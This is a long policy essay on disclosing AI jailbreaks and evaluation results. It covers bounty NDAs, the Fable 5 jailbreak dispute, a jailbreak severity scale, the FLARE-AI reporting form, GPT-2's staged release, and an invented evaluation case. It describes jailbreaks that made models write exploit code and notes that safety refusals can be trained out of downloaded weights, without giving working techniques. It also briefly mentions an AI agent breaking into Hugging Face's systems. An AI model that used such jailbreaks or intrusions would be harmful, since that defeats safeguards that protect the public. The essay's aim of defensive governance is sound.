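Google does not think disclosure programmes suit jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after defenders have seen a few examples. Anthropic's experience partly supports both sides. It blocked the reported jailbreak of Fable 5 in less than three weeks, but it does not expect ever to prevent all jailbreaks. Even if a repair is slow, that is a reason for a longer embargo, and Google would still benefit from knowing about the method in the meantime, if only to watch for people using it.

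The only reason Anthropic gives for confidentiality on its programme page is that the NDA protects the programme itself. Some of the restrictions are easy to defend. A leaked question set would reveal which biological information Anthropic most wants to protect, and details of the classifiers would help attackers avoid them. There is also a case for keeping some jailbreaks secret after they are fixed, since a method that no longer works on Claude may still work on another company's model or on downloaded weights.

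That last argument is also a reason to warn the other companies, which the NDAs do not clearly allow researchers to do. The argument does not require permanent silence, either. The Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic and OpenAI belong, already has tiers that allow a model's weaknesses to be shared more widely after a fix or a set period.

The terms may also be driving capable people away. When OpenAI announced a biological bounty for GPT-5.5, many commenters on the technology forum Hacker News objected to the NDA, and one who was interested in the work called it "a lot to ask". Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially without a guarantee of payment. We cannot tell from forum comments how many researchers stay away. The companies do not need everyone to take part, but a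 researcher who refuses the terms may still find a jailbreak and publish it.

### The Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with strong safeguards against cyberattacks. Three days later, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The two main accounts differ. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, says that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model, and that the government acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Anthropic mentions only Amazon. It says that several weaker models could find the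 same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code.

Moussouris went further and argued that the report did not show a bypass. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), she said that the researchers had made the kind of requests defenders make every day when they find, fix and test bugs. In her view, a company could not remove the model's ability to answer such requests without making it worse at repairing software.

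Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted its order on 30 June. By then, the government, Anthropic and outside experts had disagreed for more than two weeks about a single report, without a common scale for judging how serious it was.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

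In early July, Anthropic published a draft of such a scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four questions and add the scores to get a provisional level.

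| Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| How much does it add to the attacker's existing tools? | Public tools or other available models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or makes experts much faster |
| How many tasks does it work on? | A single software vulnerability | Many targets or kinds of attack |
| How easily can someone turn it into an attack? | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
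| How easily can an attacker obtain it? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it private | It is public or very easy to find |

A jailbreak that scores zero on the first question is automatically CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw just before then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored highly. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. By Anthropic's account of its own tests, the Amazon finding might also be CJS-0.

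Graders may raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it if the developer cannot fix the problem soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with another. The rule against lowering the level limits a company's ability to play down an embarrassing result, but the company can still give low scores on the four questions. The draft does not require anyone outside the company to check those scores.

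The last question also has a weakness, because a jailbreak can score zero for availability when a trusted reporter is keeping it private, even if another expert could find it in an afternoon. The UK institute needed six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5, which suggests that a reporter's silence is poor evidence that attackers lack a method.

Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and will notify the government of significant jailbreaks. The published examples are all hypothetical or historical, so they do not show whether different graders would agree about a new report. Barton-Cooper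 and Gleave welcome the scale and want similar ones for other catastrophic risks.

### FLARE-AI

Longpre and his colleagues built FLARE-AI (short for "flaw reporting for AI") to get reports to the right people, which a common scale does not do. They launched a demonstration version on 1 July 2026. Security bodies, researchers and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design.

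The reporter first answers a few questions about the kind of problem, and the FLARE-AI website then shows only the relevant fields. Six are compulsory, and a detailed report can have up to 30. This is a compromise between reporters, who wanted a short form, and companies, which need details such as the exact model version and whether it was used through a website or another product. Next, the system suggests which developers, security bodies and incident databases should receive the report, and the reporter chooses among them. A reporter can also download the report and send it themselves, without FLARE-AI storing it.

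One possible recipient is CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that reports enter VINCE, the center's coordination platform. Specialists at the center and on the university's AI security team review them and contact the affected companies if necessary. They can also assign a CVE number and publish a note, as with an ordinary software flaw. CISA replaced VINCE in September, so FLARE-AI may need a new connection.

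At its launch, FLARE-AI could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Its developers acknowledged this in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) and said they were working on connections to others. Security researchers had tried the form by reporting real flaws they had found earlier. These trials can show whether people can complete the form, but the developers have not yet shown that a report led several companies to fix the same jailbreak.

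A single form makes it easier to warn everyone, but it also increases the risk of telling too many people. FLARE-AI can send reports to databases, some of which publish what they receive, so a researcher with a biological jailbreak has to choose recipients carefully. Contracts also still apply to anyone using FLARE-AI, so a participant in Anthropic's biological programme or OpenAI's bounty would normally need that company's permission before using the form to warn other companies.

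## Which lessons transfer to AI evaluation?

AI researchers had their first big public argument about withholding a result in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to release the full model. It had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a short prompt for several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. The company published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing the term from software security.

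### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, 264 days after the announcement. Meanwhile, four research groups studied the versions it had not yet released. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible when a person had helped to select the text, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from The New York Times. They later found that readers gave the full model 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the next largest version 6.72. OpenAI said that this small difference made it more willing to release the full model. It would not have had this evidence if it had made a single decision in February.

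But nobody could use the nine months to write a patch. The closest equivalent was software that detects machine-written text, but OpenAI's detector caught only about 95 per cent of the full model's output, too little to rely on alone. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five other groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version to show how easily an attacker could do the same. According to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, the independent researcher Connor Leahy announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers.

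OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This does little to show whether the delay was necessary, because the company could not see everything people did with the smaller versions, and the public did not yet have the full one. Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity and making its work harder to check, but policy specialists were more favourable. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

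### The Partnership on AI's advice

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and campaigners, began working with OpenAI on publication norms that year. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations. Researchers should state the likely consequences of their work and how much computing power it took, which indicates who else could repeat it. They should also discuss such consequences routinely. Research leaders should look for risks early and praise people who point them out. Conferences and journals should check that authors have thought about consequences, and send risky papers to a separate panel that can suggest redaction, staged release or vetted access.

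The panel should not rely on the authors' list of risks, because authors who expect a frank answer to prevent publication will leave out some risks. The white paper also suggested exploring an advisory board like the NSABB, though it noted that the board had reversed its advice on the bird flu papers.

The Partnership on AI also identified a problem with coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in Windows can tell Microsoft, but a new way to make realistic fake video exploits human eyesight, so it is unclear whom to tell. The finder could warn people who build detectors, but would have to check who they were, and might reveal the technique while looking for them.

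### What decides whether publication helps attackers or defenders?

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their 2020 paper in response to the GPT-2 dispute. Researchers who released similar models had defended themselves with arguments from software security, saying that attackers could build the model anyway, that defenders had to study it, and that secrecy does not work. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that these arguments often hold for software flaws but may fail elsewhere.

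Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. Expert attackers may discover a result themselves or learn it from other criminals, while unskilled ones may not understand the paper. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply the result but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into this zone depends on what the researchers release. An original idea helps experts who would not have thought of it, code helps less skilled people, and a trained network helps those who cannot afford the training.

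The same two conditions apply to defenders, but it also matters how many more people will work on a solution after publication, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone. Software does well on all three. Locks do badly; after a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. Nuclear engineering does worse still, since the design of a uranium centrifuge helps someone make a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

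Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to resemble the locks more than the software, because much of it would exploit human habits. For example, criminals had already faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People have good reasons to trust a familiar voice, and no software update can stop them from doing so. Detection is only a partial defence. The team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that the articles its detector missed were harder to detect than the rest. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases. They considered only security, so some of that research may still deserve publication for other reasons.

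### How the argument has aged

The argument still fits biology well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage there and that AI may increase it.

Shevlane and Dafoe's point about whether a solution exists fits cybersecurity less well than it did in 2020. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because of its ability to find software flaws, which are the easiest kind of weakness to repair. But by November maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported, so getting solutions to everyone, Shevlane and Dafoe's other point, matters more than whether they exist. Developers can also now block jailbreaks on hosted models, which nobody could have done for GPT-2 after its release.

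AI has probably widened the Goldilocks zone as well. The 2026 study of novices found that people with little training in biology can perform at expert level with a model's help. If that is right, more of them can apply a published result.

Publication also brings fewer defences than its supporters hope. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Half released their code or prompts and half withheld them. In each half, only 4 of the 27 papers reported a flaw to someone, limited access or gave defenders specific advice. Both publishing and withholding had become substitutes for protective measures. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) suggests this is likely because the field rewards attack research more publicly and holds defence research to a higher standard. It adds that defence may lack engineering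 and maintenance more than it lacks papers.

### Five questions to ask about an artefact

Shevlane and Dafoe's factors lead to two questions about any evaluation artefact, one about repair and one about reproduction. Three more questions cover checking, change over time and self-interest, which Shevlane and Dafoe left out or discussed only briefly.

If someone can fix the problem, that person should hear first, and a waiting period makes sense. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) adds that a head start for selected defenders is useful only if they put protection in place before attackers find another route and before the public release. Suppose defenders need six months on average and attackers a year, and each side's chance of finishing stays constant over time. Defenders are then twice as likely as attackers to finish at any given moment, so they finish first in two-thirds of cases.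 A six-month head start succeeds about 52 per cent of the time and a one-year head start about 63 per cent. No delay can raise the success rate above 67 per cent, but helping the defenders work faster would raise that limit.

Withholding a result is less useful if others could soon reproduce it. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that two downloadable models matched, on a set of 70 cyber tasks, closed models released four or five months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Withholding a closed model's answers may therefore delay others by less than half a year in that field. A virology test that takes dozens of specialists to write is much harder to reproduce.

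Researchers have less reason to worry about publishing a discovery if attackers could make it themselves. But Shevlane and Dafoe consider it a poor excuse that another research group is about to publish, because each group could use the other to justify publishing, and they advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

Whether to withhold a detail depends partly on whether anyone needs it to check a safety claim. The more that depends on the claim, the better the evidence has to be. Navaie accepts clearly labelled conjectures in exploratory work, but asks for the full set of checks when a claim justifies releasing a model. It may be enough to show the detail to a few readers. METR, for example, read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*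 (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to the conclusions. Such a statement lets readers know how much the cuts matter without revealing what was cut.

The hazard of disclosing an evaluation artefact can fade or grow as models improve. A model's answer to a laboratory question becomes less valuable to an attacker once any downloadable model can give it. UK AISI found in 2025 that leading models already outperformed experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work. An elicitation method may become more dangerous, because someone can apply it to a stronger model next year. A threat model may also become more dangerous if it describes an attack that failed only for lack of expertise that AI can now supply. These artefacts need a review date, and the review may tighten or loosen a restriction.

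An organisation that gains from secrecy should not decide alone whether an artefact is too dangerous to release. It may exaggerate the danger to justify secrecy that suits it anyway, which the law professor Crootof (2019) called the pretext problem in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*. Commey points out that restricted access protects a company's subscription income whether or not it protects the public. Warnings can also be good advertising. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale after first calling models of its class too dangerous to release, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. The critic Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, concluded that the company had played the media. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) saw a difference from 2019, because this time the company could point to thousands of real software flaws. A company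 can profit from a true warning, so the fact that it gains is not evidence of how dangerous the artefact is.

### An illustration: one invented evaluation

In this invented case, a small nonprofit under contract to an AI company tests a hosted model that is already on sale. The nonprofit asks the model 200 questions about laboratory problems involving dangerous viruses. The model gets 45 per cent right at first and 60 per cent after elicitation, which combines web search, repeated attempts and extra training on solved laboratory problems. Human experts get 30 per cent. Biologists judge that 12 transcripts contain hazardous instructions. The nonprofit also finds a jailbreak that works on the model, two competitors' hosted models and one downloadable model. The company says its safeguards make the model safe to sell.

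| Question | Overall scores | Question set | Elicitation method | Hazardous transcripts | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone fix the problem? | The company can strengthen its safeguards | No | No | No | Yes on hosted models, no on downloaded copies |
| Could others soon reproduce it? | Yes, with a similar test | Only with specialists and months of work | Common techniques, yes; training data, slowly | Yes, if they have the jailbreak and know what to ask | Probably within days |
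| Who needs it to check the claim? | Everyone | A few virologists | Other evaluators | A few virologists | Other safety testers |
| Will its hazard fade or grow? | Fade | Fade slowly | Grow | Fade slowly | Fade after a fix |
| Who gains from silence? | The company | The nonprofit, whose test stays usable | Both | The company | The company |
| Disclosure route | Public, after a short embargo | Vetted access, with a yearly review | Public in part, vetted access for the rest | Redaction, with an outside reviewer's statement | Coordinated disclosure |

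The nonprofit reports the jailbreak first, to all three companies on the same day, with a 30-day embargo. It also tells the developer of the downloadable model, who can at least protect the next version. After the embargo, it publishes a description of the technique. People would disagree about whether to publish the exact text of the jailbreak. The text still works on downloaded copies, which is a reason to withhold it, but anyone with a copy can train the refusals away, so publishing the text would help them little. Some would also think 30 days is too long, given that British testers needed only six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5.

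The nonprofit publishes the overall scores when the embargo ends, together with the experts' score, the scoring rule and the number of refusals. If it published them earlier, it would tell attackers that this model was worth attacking while the jailbreak still worked. The embargo needs a fixed end, since the company would otherwise gain from fixing the jailbreak slowly. The main dispute would be over whether to name the model. The Frontier Model Forum allows evaluators to leave out the name of a model with a serious weakness. But this company is using its safeguards to justify selling the product, and customers and regulators cannot respond to a score for an anonymous model.

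An independent holder keeps the question set and shows it to vetted virologists, who can check the answer key. The public sees a few harmless examples. Each year the holder tests whether downloadable models can answer the questions. Some people would release the whole set once the models can. Others would never release it, because an attacker could learn from the choice of questions which laboratory problems they would have to solve, and that remains useful even when the answers are easy to get.

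For the elicitation method, the nonprofit publishes the number of attempts, the use of web search and the fact that extra training raised the score. It gives the training data to other evaluators and a government institute on request. This is probably the hardest of the five decisions. If other testers cannot use the method, they may score the next model at 45 per cent when it can reach 60, and wrongly call it safe. But if the data leak, attackers can use them on every later downloadable model. Sharing the data with evaluators seems easier to justify than publishing them, because the testers who need them are few and easy to identify.

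The 12 transcripts go to the company, the government institute and two outside virologists. The virologists publish a statement on whether the instructions would work. Everyone else gets a description that doesn't name the virus or give the steps. A journalist or legislator might reasonably object that the public has to trust two people chosen by the nonprofit. Someone more cautious might want the nonprofit to delete its copies after the review, but then nobody could re-examine the judgement.

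### Where the precedents break down

Project Zero can test most products without asking the vendor, so a vendor that dislikes its deadlines cannot stop the testing. AI evaluators usually need the company's permission to see a model before release or with its safeguards off. An evaluator that publishes against a company's wishes may lose access to the next model, which makes any deadline it sets less credible. David Relman could not name the company whose chatbot he had tested. The best reviews so far have depended on the company's consent. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic risk report, it saw the full and redacted drafts and commented publicly on the cuts, but Anthropic had chosen to share the drafts. Physicists and biologists who reviewed risky papers also had conflicts of interest, but the authors could not exclude them from the next review.

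A second difference comes from open weights. Because nobody can repair downloaded copies, the useful time for a warning is before the weights are published, and that time can be short. Moonshot, a Chinese company, opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. UK AISI and CAISI, its American counterpart, tested the model in between. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the most recent leading models. If the result had been alarming, the two institutes would have had days to persuade a foreign company to wait. Even after publication, not everyone can run the model immediately. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors, which excludes most casual attackers and most small defenders.

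A software flaw also affects only particular versions of particular products. An elicitation method can work on models from many companies, including models not yet built, so no list of affected vendors can be complete and no single fix can end the embargo. The botulinum toxin is a closer precedent than a software bug, but it was one sequence from one strain. A team with an elicitation method has to judge how dangerous it would be when used on the strongest model likely to appear while the method remains useful.

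### The case for more openness

Withholding something delays only people who have no other way to get it, and it may delay defenders more than attackers. Commey makes this argument about open-weight models, but it also applies to elicitation methods. With his starting values, well-equipped attackers take an average of 1.05 years to obtain an equivalent model, and ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. After one year of restriction, an attacker has a 61 per cent chance of having one and a defender has a 50 per cent chance. Releasing the model at the start would have raised both chances to 100 per cent, a gain of 39 percentage points for the attacker and 50 for the defender.

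In July 2026, for example, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The response team asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, but safeguards meant to stop attackers made the models refuse, because the records contained real attack commands. The team instead analysed the more than 17,000 recorded events with a downloadable Chinese model on its own computers. Hugging Face recommended keeping a vetted model in reserve for such work. It did not conclude that companies should remove their safeguards.

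Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct, such as the claim that no antitoxin worked against the new botulinum toxin. It made Anthropic's monitoring look stronger than METR judged it to be. If companies decide what to hide about their own products, the errors that favour them will last longest.

The weak point in Commey's comparison of experts and defenders is that it leaves out casual attackers, who have almost no other way to get a capability and so gain nearly the full 100 points from its release. When he adds casual misuse and irreversible harm, any of his four release policies can come out best, depending on inputs that nobody has measured.

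### The case for more restraint

*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, starts from the fact that a laboratory can publish a withheld finding later but cannot withdraw a published one. Past releases are also a poor guide to future ones. GPT-2 caused no known disaster, but it could not troubleshoot a laboratory experiment. An elicitation method that seems harmless today will still be available when people can download much stronger models. Evaluators also cannot count on publication to produce a defence in the meantime, since so few of the papers on AI cyberattacks offered one.

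The asymmetry between publishing and withholding is weaker in practice than in theory. A restriction is lifted only if somebody has a reason to lift it, and a company that benefits from secrecy has little reason to. Withholding a method can also harm people if another evaluator, lacking that method, passes a dangerous model as safe. Withholding is therefore easiest to defend for hazardous answers and specialised training data, and hardest to defend for scores, grading rules and the fact that something has been withheld.

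Wasil and colleagues suggest that researchers store findings in private, time-stamped repositories and share them with people who have a good reason to ask. The time stamp would prove who had a result first, as the original submission dates did for the physicists who held back their papers in 1940. An evaluator could then delay publishing without losing credit to a less careful rival.
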